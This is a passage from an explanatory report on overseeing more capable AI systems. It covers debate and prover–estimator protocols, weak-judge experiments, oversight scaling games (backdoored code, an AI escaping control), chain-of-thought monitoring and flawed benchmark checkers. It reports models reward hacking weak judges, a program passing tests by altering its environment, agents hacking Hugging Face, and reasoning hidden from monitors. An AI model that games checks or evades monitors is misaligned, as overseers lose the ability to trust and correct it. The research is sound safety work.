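In the sum, the honest program could always find the error by calculating every running total, but here it can't always find the flaw. The judge can't just side with a debater who insists that there must be a flaw somewhere, because then any long and correct argument would lose to the same complaint. In Barnes's work, arguments with flaws that the honest debater couldn't locate also arose in practice.

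The doubly-efficient method avoids this problem by requiring the debater to write out the whole argument in advance, in enough detail for a person to judge any part of it. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works. This gives up much of the advantage of narrowing the dispute step by step.

Prover–estimator debate is designed to keep that advantage. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The process repeats until the question is small enough for a person to answer. The prover gains by identifying errors in the estimates.

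Suppose the dishonest prover divides the possible factors into four ranges. The estimator can report that exactly one range contains a factor, so the number isn't prime, and give each range a 1 in 4 chance of being that one. The prover has to find a badly wrong estimate but, like the estimator, doesn't know which range contains the factor. If it picks a range at random and divides it into four again, the estimated chance for each new range is 1 in 16. After five rounds, it is 1 in 1,024. A range at that stage almost certainly contains no factor, so the estimate is nearly correct and the prover gains very little.

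The method can put honest provers at a disadvantage, because an estimator can also cast doubt on a true argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the chance that such errors change the conclusion is at most *ρ* × *ε*. For example, if two-thirds of all studies find a drug effective, the conclusion that most studies do would be overturned only if a quarter of the favourable ones were wrong, so *ρ* is 4. If each study has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion is wrong is then at most 4 per cent.

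The sum of 1,024 numbers is far less stable because one wrong addition makes the total wrong. If each addition has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, and the errors never occur together, an error somewhere is almost certain. The method is most useful where many pieces of evidence independently support a conclusion, and much less useful where the conclusion depends on a long chain of steps.

An honest prover can win against any estimator if it has a stable argument made up of claims it can answer. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computing, even if the argument is unstable. When the method errs, it therefore tends to reject true claims rather than accept false ones. These results describe what the best strategies achieve, and training would still have to find them. The theory is also recent and easy to get wrong. The July 2026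 version of the paper corrects an error in its main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

### Proving work to an overseer without a rival

Chen and colleagues ask whether a single untrusted system could prove its work to a weaker overseer, with no opponent to point out false claims. Cryptographers have known for decades how to do this for precisely defined computations. But many AI tasks depend on human judgements, which no one can write down as a program. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every task of this kind.

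For example, suppose a system reports which of a contract's 1,000 clauses people would approve, and concludes that the number of approved clauses is odd. Changing any one answer would make the number even. If the answers follow no pattern, an overseer who checks 999 of them could still miss an error that makes the conclusion wrong.

A claim that people would approve most of the clauses is much easier to check. If they would really approve only 300, the system has to misreport about 200 answers to reach a majority. An overseer who checks 20 answers at random has a 99 per cent chance of finding one of these false answers, and 20 checks would be equally effective for a million clauses. Chen and colleagues prove that one system is enough for tasks of this kind, where a few wrong answers can't change the result. They add that makers can sometimes give a task this property, for instance by asking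 several people each question and taking the majority answer.

The result about single systems comes closer to proving inherent difficulty than the halting argument does, because it covers every method the system might use to try to convince the overseer. But it applies only to an overseer who can't check every answer and has no other help. A second system that knew the answers could point to the misreported clause, and the overseer would have to check only that clause.

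## Can a weaker supervisor oversee a more capable system?

The proofs about debate describe what ideal debaters could achieve, but real overseers may have to judge systems more capable than themselves. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how an overseer's chance of success changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which one side monitors or judges the other, then extrapolated the results to larger gaps than they could test.

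### Ratings for both sides

The study uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the system's rating is *g* points higher than the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*g*/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. An overseer rated 200 points below its opponent wins 24 per cent of the time, and one rated 400 points below wins 9.1 per cent of the time.

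Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. A 400-point lead means people would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about ten times in eleven. They also gave each model two ratings for each game, one for its skill as the overseer and one for beating the overseer.

The researchers expect skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. A model that can't follow the game stays at the lowest skill level, however much it improves at other things. Above some threshold, each extra point of general rating adds a fixed amount of skill. Once a model plays perfectly, more ability adds nothing. They tested this with a counting game in which two players take turns adding from 1 to 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total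 to 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose, so a more capable model can't improve on one that has worked this out. The results roughly followed the three stages, with some exceptions among the weaker models.

The middle stage determines how much a gap in general ability matters. If a system's 400-point lead in general ability makes it only 100 points better than its overseer at the game, the overseer wins 36 per cent of the time. The figure of 9.1 per cent applies to a single game in which each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles and neither role has an advantage.

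### Four games

The table shows the overseer's estimated success rate when the system's general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's. The last column gives the difference in game ratings that would produce each rate in a single contest.

| Game | The overseer's job | Role that gains more from general ability | Overseer's success | Equivalent difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group through discussion and votes | Overseer | 13.5% | 323 points behind |
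| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue for opposite ones | Overseer | 51.7% | 12 points ahead |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malicious function in a program | System | 10.0% | 382 points behind |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company's control | Overseer | 9.4% | 394 points behind |

The 51.7 per cent success rate in Debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games. The trend within Debate is more encouraging. On three of the four sets of questions, more capable judges chose the right answer more often, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On the fourth, neither side's ability made much difference.

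In Backdoor Code, an attacking model alters a program so that it gives a wrong output on one secret input but still passes its tests. More capable attackers won more often, but only because more of their altered programs worked. They were no more likely to get a working one past the overseer. This gain stops once all of an attacker's altered programs work, but the estimate of 10.0 per cent assumes that attackers' ratings keep rising, so it may be much too pessimistic. In the games that Engels and colleagues ran, even the strongest attackers beat the weakest overseers only about half the time.

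In Wargames, the monitor's estimated success is the lowest of the four, even though general ability made models better monitors but hardly better at escaping. This suggests that the rules favoured the escaping side from the start. Another model narrated the story and decided at the end whether the AI had escaped, so the result may depend on how that model writes such stories. The stories had some odd features, including a scientist named Anya Sharma who appeared in 12 per cent of the games.

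The task matters so much because games differ in how large a head start one side has, how much ability helps in each role, and how often pure guessing succeeds.

### A chain of overseers

The estimates also cover oversight that crosses a large capability gap in small steps. A trusted model oversees one that is slightly more capable. If that succeeds, developers trust the second model to oversee a third, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole process succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

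A chain helps only in games that favour the overseer. The following figures apply the study's formula to a gap of 400 points, assuming that ability turns into skill point for point in both roles:

| Links | Neither role has an advantage | The overseer has a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 58% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 56% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52% |

Without an advantage, the overseer at each link is still more likely to lose than to win, so adding links only adds chances to fail. Two links are best when the overseer has the advantage. For some larger gaps, Engels and colleagues calculate that a chain could raise the success rate from about 5 per cent to about 95 per cent. The success rates for the four games already use the best number of links, so changing that number wouldn't improve them.

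These calculations treat the links as independent, but a mistake at one link might make mistakes at later ones more or less likely. The study tested only single links, so it did not measure this effect. Developers would also need to know that a link had worked before trusting the next model, which is itself an oversight problem.

### Does an argument help a weak judge?

The overseer's job differs between Mafia and Wargames, so comparing them can't show whether more help would let an overseer do a particular job better. Experiments on debate can show this because they give judges different kinds of help with the same questions.

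The first results of debate experiments were mixed. In 2022, short debates between people failed to improve judges' answers to questions about long stories. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues had more success in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their debaters could read a story that the judges couldn't see, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

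Khan's team compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and researchers make it defend the wrong answer half the time. Recchia and colleagues recount that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so became less accurate. This result is a useful warning about persuasive advisers, but assigning the wrong answer so often makes consultancy easy to beat. A judge who always agreed would be right only half the time, whereas a real adviser might be right much more often.

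In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used weaker models as judges across a wide range of tasks. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier benefit of debate probably came from debaters finding relevant passages for the judge, which is less useful when it can read them itself.

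*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer models on programming problems and visual puzzles. The stronger model solves a problem and defends its answer to a weaker judge. In the debates, a second copy of the stronger model acts as a critic that can agree or disagree. The gains below are in points of macro-F1, a score that weights the judge's performance on right and wrong answers equally.

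| Stronger model and judge | Stronger model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |

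The critic helped in three of the five pairings, the two with the largest gaps and the one with the smallest, and made no clear difference in the other two. Where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. The main benefit was that judges approved fewer wrong answers. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

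Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings can't establish a general rule. The gain measures how much the critic improved the judge's verdicts, so a judge could gain 14 points and still make many mistakes.

Some judges may do better with a less combative format than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. With one pair of advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better than with debate, but two stronger judges did about 3 or 4 per cent worse. So the best format seems to depend on how capable the judge is.

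### Training on a weak judge's verdicts

Developers can use a judge's verdicts to train the system being judged, but this can reward the system for finding the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied this with mathematics problems. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on the verdicts of a smaller model, Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. They used an answer key only to measure the results.

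When a single model learned to convince the judge, its reward kept rising while its answers became less accurate, because the judge approved more and more wrong solutions. Adding a critic that was rewarded when the judge rejected a solution kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without, compared with 77.3 per cent when it trained on the correct answers. The judge could solve only 66.7 per cent of the problems itself.

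The difference in best accuracy is small, but avoiding the later decline could matter more. Without an answer key, developers would not know when the model's accuracy had peaked and might keep training long after it began to fall.

In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every question because length impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though the limit also excluded some useful explanation. They expect that training debaters without such limits will usually produce critics that exploit the judge.

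They also widened the gap between the judge and the model by making the judge weaker. The model trained without a critic then learned to fool the judge sooner, but adding a round of debate compensated for this.

### People as judges

Human judges may respond to debate differently from AI models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific developments, such as "mirror life", before and after showing them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In another group, who questioned a single adviser instead, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

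This is promising, but the debate group started well below the 50 per cent that guessing would give, so some of its improvement may be luck. It finished only about eight points above that level. The people who were most confident after the debate were more reliable. In a larger sample that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61 per cent of all answers were correct, compared with 75 per cent of the answers given with at least 85 per cent confidence, which made up just over a quarter of the total. An organisation could act on the confident answers and send the rest to an expert.

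Weaker AI judges gained less from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, though that drop could be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Very weak judges may be unable to use the arguments. Adding more judges may not help, since Carro and colleagues found no significant improvement in final verdicts when they expanded panels of AI judges from three to seven.

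People also have beliefs about the system they are judging. Participants in the first study by Recchia and colleagues knew that the model was usually right. Half of them read its arguments for both possible answers before talking to it, which made them defer to it less. On average, someone who started out undecided would have ended up about 74 per cent confident in the model's answer after reading both arguments, compared with 83 per cent without reading them. Those who read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong, but there was no clear benefit overall.

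In the second study, participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Research, like argument, can strengthen a mistaken belief if the overseer mostly notices evidence that agrees with it, and this can happen even when the model is strong.

### What persuasive AI means for a judge

Debate relies on the truth having an advantage in an argument. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style can outweigh that advantage. In the study, 369 people read debates about detective stories and judged which suspect was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon or extra length. Judges shifted towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the right person.

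The experiment probably exaggerates how much such devices harm an ordinary debate, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge. They also manipulated only one side at a time. In training, both debaters could learn the same tricks. The effects might then cancel out, but the judge would have less useful arguments to work with. The estimates for each device were too imprecise to show that any of them works alone.

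Future judges may face much better persuaders than these. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first posted in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with laypeople, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. They report that AI changed people's attitudes by 6.0 percentage points more than the debaters did. The gap was still 4.1 points after the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said.

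Much of this advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied almost immediately, while the champions wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached champions, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. A judge who needed three minutes to check each claim would need nearly two hours for the unrestricted conversation but only 36 minutes for the restricted one.

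Surprisingly, true and false claims were about equally associated with changes of attitude, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that the other side had made things up. Most of the AI's effect had disappeared when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, but that wouldn't help a judge who has to decide immediately whether to approve something.

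These results count against overseeing an AI by asking it to explain itself. They are less informative about debate, because the listeners heard only one persuader, with no opponent to expose its false claims. An equally fast opponent might expose falsehoods as quickly as the first AI produced them, or it might leave the judge with twice as many claims to check. The study also measured changes in attitude, so it doesn't show how often people would give a wrong verdict on a question with a known answer.

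Limiting the debaters would reduce that burden. Hackenburg and colleagues removed the AI's lead over coached champions by restricting the speed and length of its responses, and Kenton and colleagues used a word limit to stop critics from overwhelming the judge. But even a restricted AI was as persuasive as some of the best human debaters, so it could still persuade a judge of something false despite a word limit.

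AI debaters have not always been this strong. In *This House Debates AI*, the older model Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2 per cent of its debates against 20 experienced human debaters. That study used formal debates and asked raters who had won, so its results aren't directly comparable with measures of attitude change.

### Is it the gap or the game?

This evidence could mean that the capability gap itself makes oversight fail. In the games that Engels and colleagues studied, estimated oversight success generally falls as the gap grows. Stronger advisers misled Khan's judges more often, and a weaker judge was easier to exploit in training. If these trends continue, helping the overseer might only delay the overseer's failure.

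On the other reading, the outcome depends on the task and on the help the overseer receives. The different results for the four games are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because Debate's lead comes largely from the fact that a guess is right half the time. A company looking for malicious code can't make its job easier by switching to questions with two possible answers. Experiments that keep the task the same and add a critic are more convincing, and some show large improvements without making the judge itself more capable.

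The toy games can't settle how well oversight will work at much larger gaps in ability. Engels and colleagues used models with general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a span of 274 points, so every figure for a gap of 400 is an extrapolation. The ratings reflect which answers people like, which is only a rough guide to ability. The researchers instructed the models to play villains, and the hidden malicious functions were often obvious to people. A system with its own reasons to deceive, and more practice, might be much better at it.

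The later experiments use stronger models, but most rely on questions with known answers. They provide little evidence about fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, where the judge's own standards may be wrong and an honest critic might lose as a result. Like all tests of existing designs, they also can't show that the difficulty is inherent.

A better test would keep the task the same and vary both the capability gap and the help the supervisor gets over a wide range. If every kind of help stopped working at about the same gap, the first reading would look much stronger. The five pairings in Elasky and colleagues are a small step towards such a test. In that study, the critic still helped when the stronger model could solve five times as many puzzles as the judge.

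## Which design choices make supervision easier, and what do they cost?

A developer can make a system easier to oversee by changing what it does, how fast it acts, or what evidence it gives the overseer. Rest breaks, training and other remedies aimed at the overseer leave the system as it is. Each design change has drawbacks, and if they are too great, the redesigned system no longer does the original job.

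### Smaller territory and hard limits

A system that steers only on divided highways rarely meets oncoming traffic, pedestrians or junctions, so its driver has fewer kinds of error to watch for. The restriction doesn't help her stay alert, and may make her more complacent because the system fails less often on easy roads. The restriction also needs enforcement, because if it appears only in the manual, the driver has to judge whether each road qualifies and may get it wrong. She doesn't have to make that judgement if the car checks its position against a map and lets her turn the system on only on divided highways.

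Restricting a driving system to motorways makes it easier to supervise but limits where it can be used. How much this matters depends on the buyer. A haulage firm with depots beside motorways loses almost nothing, while a commuter who wanted help in city traffic has a system that doesn't do what she bought it for.

Hard limits restrict what a system can do rather than where it can do it. Many hospital infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, contain a library of permitted doses. The hospital can set a soft limit, which triggers a warning the nurse can override, and a hard limit, which she can't exceed. Suppose the usual rate for a drug is 5 milligrams an hour and the hard limit is 20. If a nurse means to enter 5.0 but leaves out the decimal point and enters 50, the pump won't start, which protects the patient from the overdose even if nobody notices the mistake.

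The pump will still accept 15 for a patient who should get 5, or a normal dose of the wrong drug. Lowering the hard limit to 10 would stop the first error, but it would also stop a doctor from giving 12 to the rare patient who needs it. A soft limit at 10 would allow that dose, but it relies on a nurse who may already have dismissed many false alarms that day.

A drug pump with well-chosen dose limits delivers ordinary doses as well as a pump without them. But such limits work only where someone can specify the dangerous range in advance, as a pharmacist can for a drug.

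### Slower and reversible actions

Slowing a system gives the overseer time to understand an action, and making the action reversible lets her undo it if she misjudges it. Software companies often combine the two by releasing a change to a few users first. If a company with 100,000 customers tries a change on 1,000 of them for a day, a fault found that day affects 1 per cent of customers, and the company can restore the old version.

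This doesn't help with faults that take longer to appear. Restoring the old version also can't undo effects that outlast the change, such as an email already sent.

Overseers of AI agents can similarly block a suspicious action, undo it, or have the system produce another one. These safeguards work best when harmful actions are easy to recognize. The experts UK AISI interviewed disagreed about whether such measures are enough to prevent harm when the overseer sees only a system's actions and not its reasoning.

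How much time a company loses by waiting depends on whether its changes build on one another. If each test takes a day, the company can test 20 independent changes at once and lose one day, but it loses 20 days if each change builds on the one before. A slower system can still do the original job unless the job itself requires speed, as fuel injection does.

### Answers with a machine-checkable proof

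A system can also supply a proof that its answer is right, in a form that a simple program can check. Lean is a widely used language and program for this purpose. The system writes out every step of the proof, and Lean checks that each one follows from the axioms or earlier results. This reduces the problem of volume, because the overseer can know that the argument is valid without reading it.

Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much checking work can be saved. It states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took about a year to repair. The published proof is 129 pages long.

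In August 2026, AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude wrote a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean could check. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines. That is about 100,000 lines for each page of Wiles's paper, partly because the Lean version must also include proofs of results that Wiles could cite.

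People wrote only one line of all this, the statement of the theorem. Anthropic's more technical account, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, describes how the agents wrote the intermediate statements and usually checked one another's before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones. These checks saved effort, but the result doesn't depend on them, because Lean should reject any proof of a false statement. A comparison program confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, and a second independent program also checked the proof. Using several checkers is sensible because the software can have faults. The security firm Trail of Bits, which published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), found one outside Lean's core that has since been repaired.

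A person must still check that the formal statement matches the intended meaning. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts its customers by name, and its specification requires only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same customers as the input. Mathematicians face similar problems. For instance, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning.

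Fermat's theorem is an unusually easy case because its statement is one line about whole numbers. Other theorems concern objects whose definitions fill many pages, and a person has to check those definitions too. A member of one formalisation team called this checking an important part of human supervision and said the team had checked the critical statements by hand (Lean Zulip Chat Archive, 2025).

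OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave mathematicians a much larger checking problem in October 2026, when it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Many of the results came with Lean proofs, but two days later 162 of the manuscripts, or 22 per cent, had been verified in Lean, according to Actu Alt Plus' French news article *OpenAI et les maths* (2026).

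OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error in one of them, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. It also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. The proof checker Lean is good at catching sign errors in proofs, but it can't check whether a hypothesis is the one mathematicians care about or whether a citation credits the right person.

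Machine-checked proofs also take a lot of computation to produce. The Fermat project used about six billion output tokens (fragments of text), or some 200,000 for each intermediate theorem, to verify a result whose proof people already knew. Such proofs may also not help the reader understand the result. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results verified in Lean but considers this an appeal to authority, since he hasn't convinced himself of them. Anthropic agrees that a formal proof shouldn't replace an explanation people can follow.

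A system that supplies formal proofs gives people all they need to know whether a theorem is true, but only part of what they need to understand why. Fuzzy tasks have no exact statement to prove.

### Models that people can read

Some models are simple enough for an overseer to inspect directly. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers give up this advantage too readily. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

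One of her examples is a model that predicts whether the police will arrest a defendant again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that may use more than 130 factors. A judge can read the whole model in a few seconds, see what it leaves out, and object to its use of sex.

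Rudin also explains why simple models that fit the data well should often exist. When data are noisy, many different models fit them almost equally well, and a large collection of good models probably includes a simple one. She is sceptical of the usual alternative of keeping the complicated model and adding a program that explains its decisions. If the explanations always matched the model's decisions, the explaining program could replace the model. If they match only 90 per cent of the time, the overseer has a wrong account of one decision in ten and doesn't know which.

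Rudin's case is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and convictions. It is much weaker for images and language, where a single pixel or letter means little. Neural networks have outperformed simpler methods on such data for over a decade, and nobody has built a short list of rules that can write software. Rudin points to image classifiers that explain their answers by comparing parts of a picture with parts of known examples, and that are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. But these classifiers still use a neural network to determine which parts look alike.

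A readable model doesn't always help the overseer. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded them. The participants were not property experts, who might have used it better.

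In credit scoring or bail decisions, a readable model can do everything a complicated one does, so developers should at least try using one. No readable model comes close to doing the work of a coding agent or a chatbot.

### Reasoning in readable text

Language models are too large to read this way, but many write out their reasoning before they answer or act. An overseer or a monitoring program can read this chain of thought and may discover a bad plan before the model carries it out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that developers typically reward a model for its final answer without grading its reasoning directly, so the reasoning may contain intentions that the model has learned to keep out of its answers.

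OpenAI offers some evidence that monitoring AI agents' reasoning is useful. In 2026 the company's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring their reasoning would probably have caught them if it had been running. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites this as a sign of what is at stake, but it is OpenAI's own estimate of how a safeguard it was not running would have performed.

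Developers may not keep this safeguard. In *Loss of Oversight*, the full report behind the UK AI Security Institute's summary, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues studied how the safeguard and other sources of evidence might deteriorate. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-governmental organisations and universities, and added their own analysis. They looked at models' behaviour, written reasoning, internal activity and memory, and at training models to be honest. For each source, they asked what oversight relies on, how that could be lost, and what developers could do to keep it.

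The researchers also rated the likelihood and severity of each kind of loss in the period before AI research is fully automated. "Likely" means a chance of 55 to 75 per cent. The ratings are their own judgements, so they are useful for deciding what to watch but don't measure how fast oversight is declining.

Taylor and colleagues consider chain of thought the most informative source for monitoring at present. Overseers would lose it if models reasoned in their internal states instead of in readable text, a design called latent reasoning. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant. If they do, overseers could still watch a model's actions, but that alone isn't sufficient, and techniques for reading its internal activity aren't mature enough to replace chain of thought.

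Taylor and his co-authors advise developers to keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, and to leave the most informative sources out of training. A model that loses reward for writing down a bad plan may learn to carry it out without writing it down. For the same reason, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that, other things being equal, developers avoid training the reasoning to "look nice".

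Reasoning in text is slow for a model. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, whereas the internal state that produced it may consist of thousands of numbers. In a standard model, a chain of reasoning with more steps than the network has layers must pass through these tokens. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes latent reasoning as giving up a readable chain in exchange for efficiency. But models learn to reason in language from vast amounts of human writing, and *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) suggests that moving them away from language would take a lot of further training.

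A model's written reasoning may be incomplete even when it is readable. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies reasoning that does not appear in the text a model produces. Davies and Bearman list five conditions for useful monitoring of written reasoning. The model must need to write out its complex reasoning, the text must be readable, and it must reflect what the model actually computes. The monitor must recognise harmful behaviour, and the text must add something to what the model's actions already reveal. If each condition held independently 90 per cent of the time, all five would hold about 59 per cent of the time.

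OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, but still released it. Davies and Bearman think companies may hesitate to accept the drawbacks of readable reasoning unless their competitors do too, and they propose that all companies publish an indicator for each of the five conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published some of these indicators, but none has published all of them.

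For now, keeping the reasoning in text seems to reduce performance only a little, since no leading model is known to have switched to latent reasoning. That could change if latent reasoning turned out to solve problems that written reasoning couldn't. A model that wrote everything down would then be easier to oversee but unable to solve those problems.

### Software that checks the output

An automatic checker can examine every output, however many there are, without the lapses in concentration that affect human reviewers. Adding one doesn't reduce the original system's abilities, so this seems to be the design choice with the fewest drawbacks. But the overseer then has to rely on the checker to judge outputs correctly.

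In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) audited the checkers of several benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks for testing AI agents. A checker decides whether an agent has succeeded. The researchers ran answers they knew to be right or wrong through the real checkers and counted a flaw as confirmed only if the verdict was wrong or inconsistent.

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Tasks with a confirmed flaw | Typical flaw |
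|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam (technical work) | 82 | 27 | Accepts a wrong answer |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 106 | 36 | Gives full marks to a solution with a piece missing |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 146 | 57 | Accepts an agent that skips a required step |
| MCP-Atlas (use of software tools) | 500 | 72 | Changes its verdict when it sees the same answer twice |

For Agents' Last Exam, an AI agent read about 43,000 lines of the checkers' code and reported 723 possible flaws. A second agent tried to refute them, and 158 survived. The researchers tested 70 of these and confirmed 36, but 31 tests were inconclusive because the official solution didn't get full marks on their computers. Counting the surviving flaws they didn't test would raise the number of affected tasks from 27 to 62.

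Some of the flaws are serious. One task asks an agent to process customers' transactions, but its checker compares only five totals, so it gives full marks even if the agent assigns every transaction to an "unknown customer". Of the 158 surviving flaws, 91 made a checker too lenient and 29 made it too strict.

A flawed checker can still be useful. The audit looked for weaknesses, so finding flawed checkers in a third of tasks doesn't mean that a third of wrong answers get through. On the τ²-bench tasks where some nearly correct answers passed, the checkers still caught 53 per cent of such answers on average. Flaws matter more when developers train a system on a checker's verdicts, because the system can learn to exploit the flaws, as happened with the weak judge of mathematics problems.

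Checkers written by a model have the opposite problem: they reject correct work. Zhang and colleagues built a tool that uses a model to write checkers, and on one benchmark its checkers accepted only 45 per cent of the official solutions. In *VerifierBench* (2026), between 68 and 75 of 222 model-written checkers rejected every answer they were given, right or wrong. Such a checker lets no errors through, but someone has to review all the correct work it rejects.

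Better checkers are possible with enough effort. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a checker for agents that operate websites. One older checker had accepted at least 22 per cent of failed attempts as successes, and another at least 45 per cent. The new one accepted almost none. An expert spent three weeks and 32 experiments designing it, while an automated research agent took about a day to build one roughly 70 per cent as good.

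The system must also be unable to alter the software that checks it. Zhang and colleagues mention a program that scored 100 per cent on three coding benchmarks without solving any task, because the tests ran in an environment it could alter. Restricting where an agent may act can protect the checking software.

### One coding job under four designs

The following example, with illustrative numbers, compares four ways of doing the same job. A firm needs 100 changes a week to its billing software and has 40 staff hours a week to spend on them. A change that people make themselves takes two hours, including review. The review times are how long an experienced programmer would need to catch 90 per cent of the faults in time to prevent serious harm.

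| Design | Review minutes per change | Staff hours a week | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may change anything | 30 | 50 | Nothing |
| The agent may change only screens and reports | 15 | 95 | The agent's help with 40 of the changes |
| The agent explains its plan, and each change reaches a few customers first | 20 | 33 | One day per change |
| The agent supplies a proof where the firm has an exact specification | 12 with a proof, 30 without | 43 | Computing time for the proofs |

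The restricted agent halves the review time per change but nearly doubles the total work, because people have to make 40 changes by hand. It is easy to supervise mainly because it does less. The agent that supplies proofs does the whole job, but the firm has exact specifications for only 25 of the changes, so most still need a full review.
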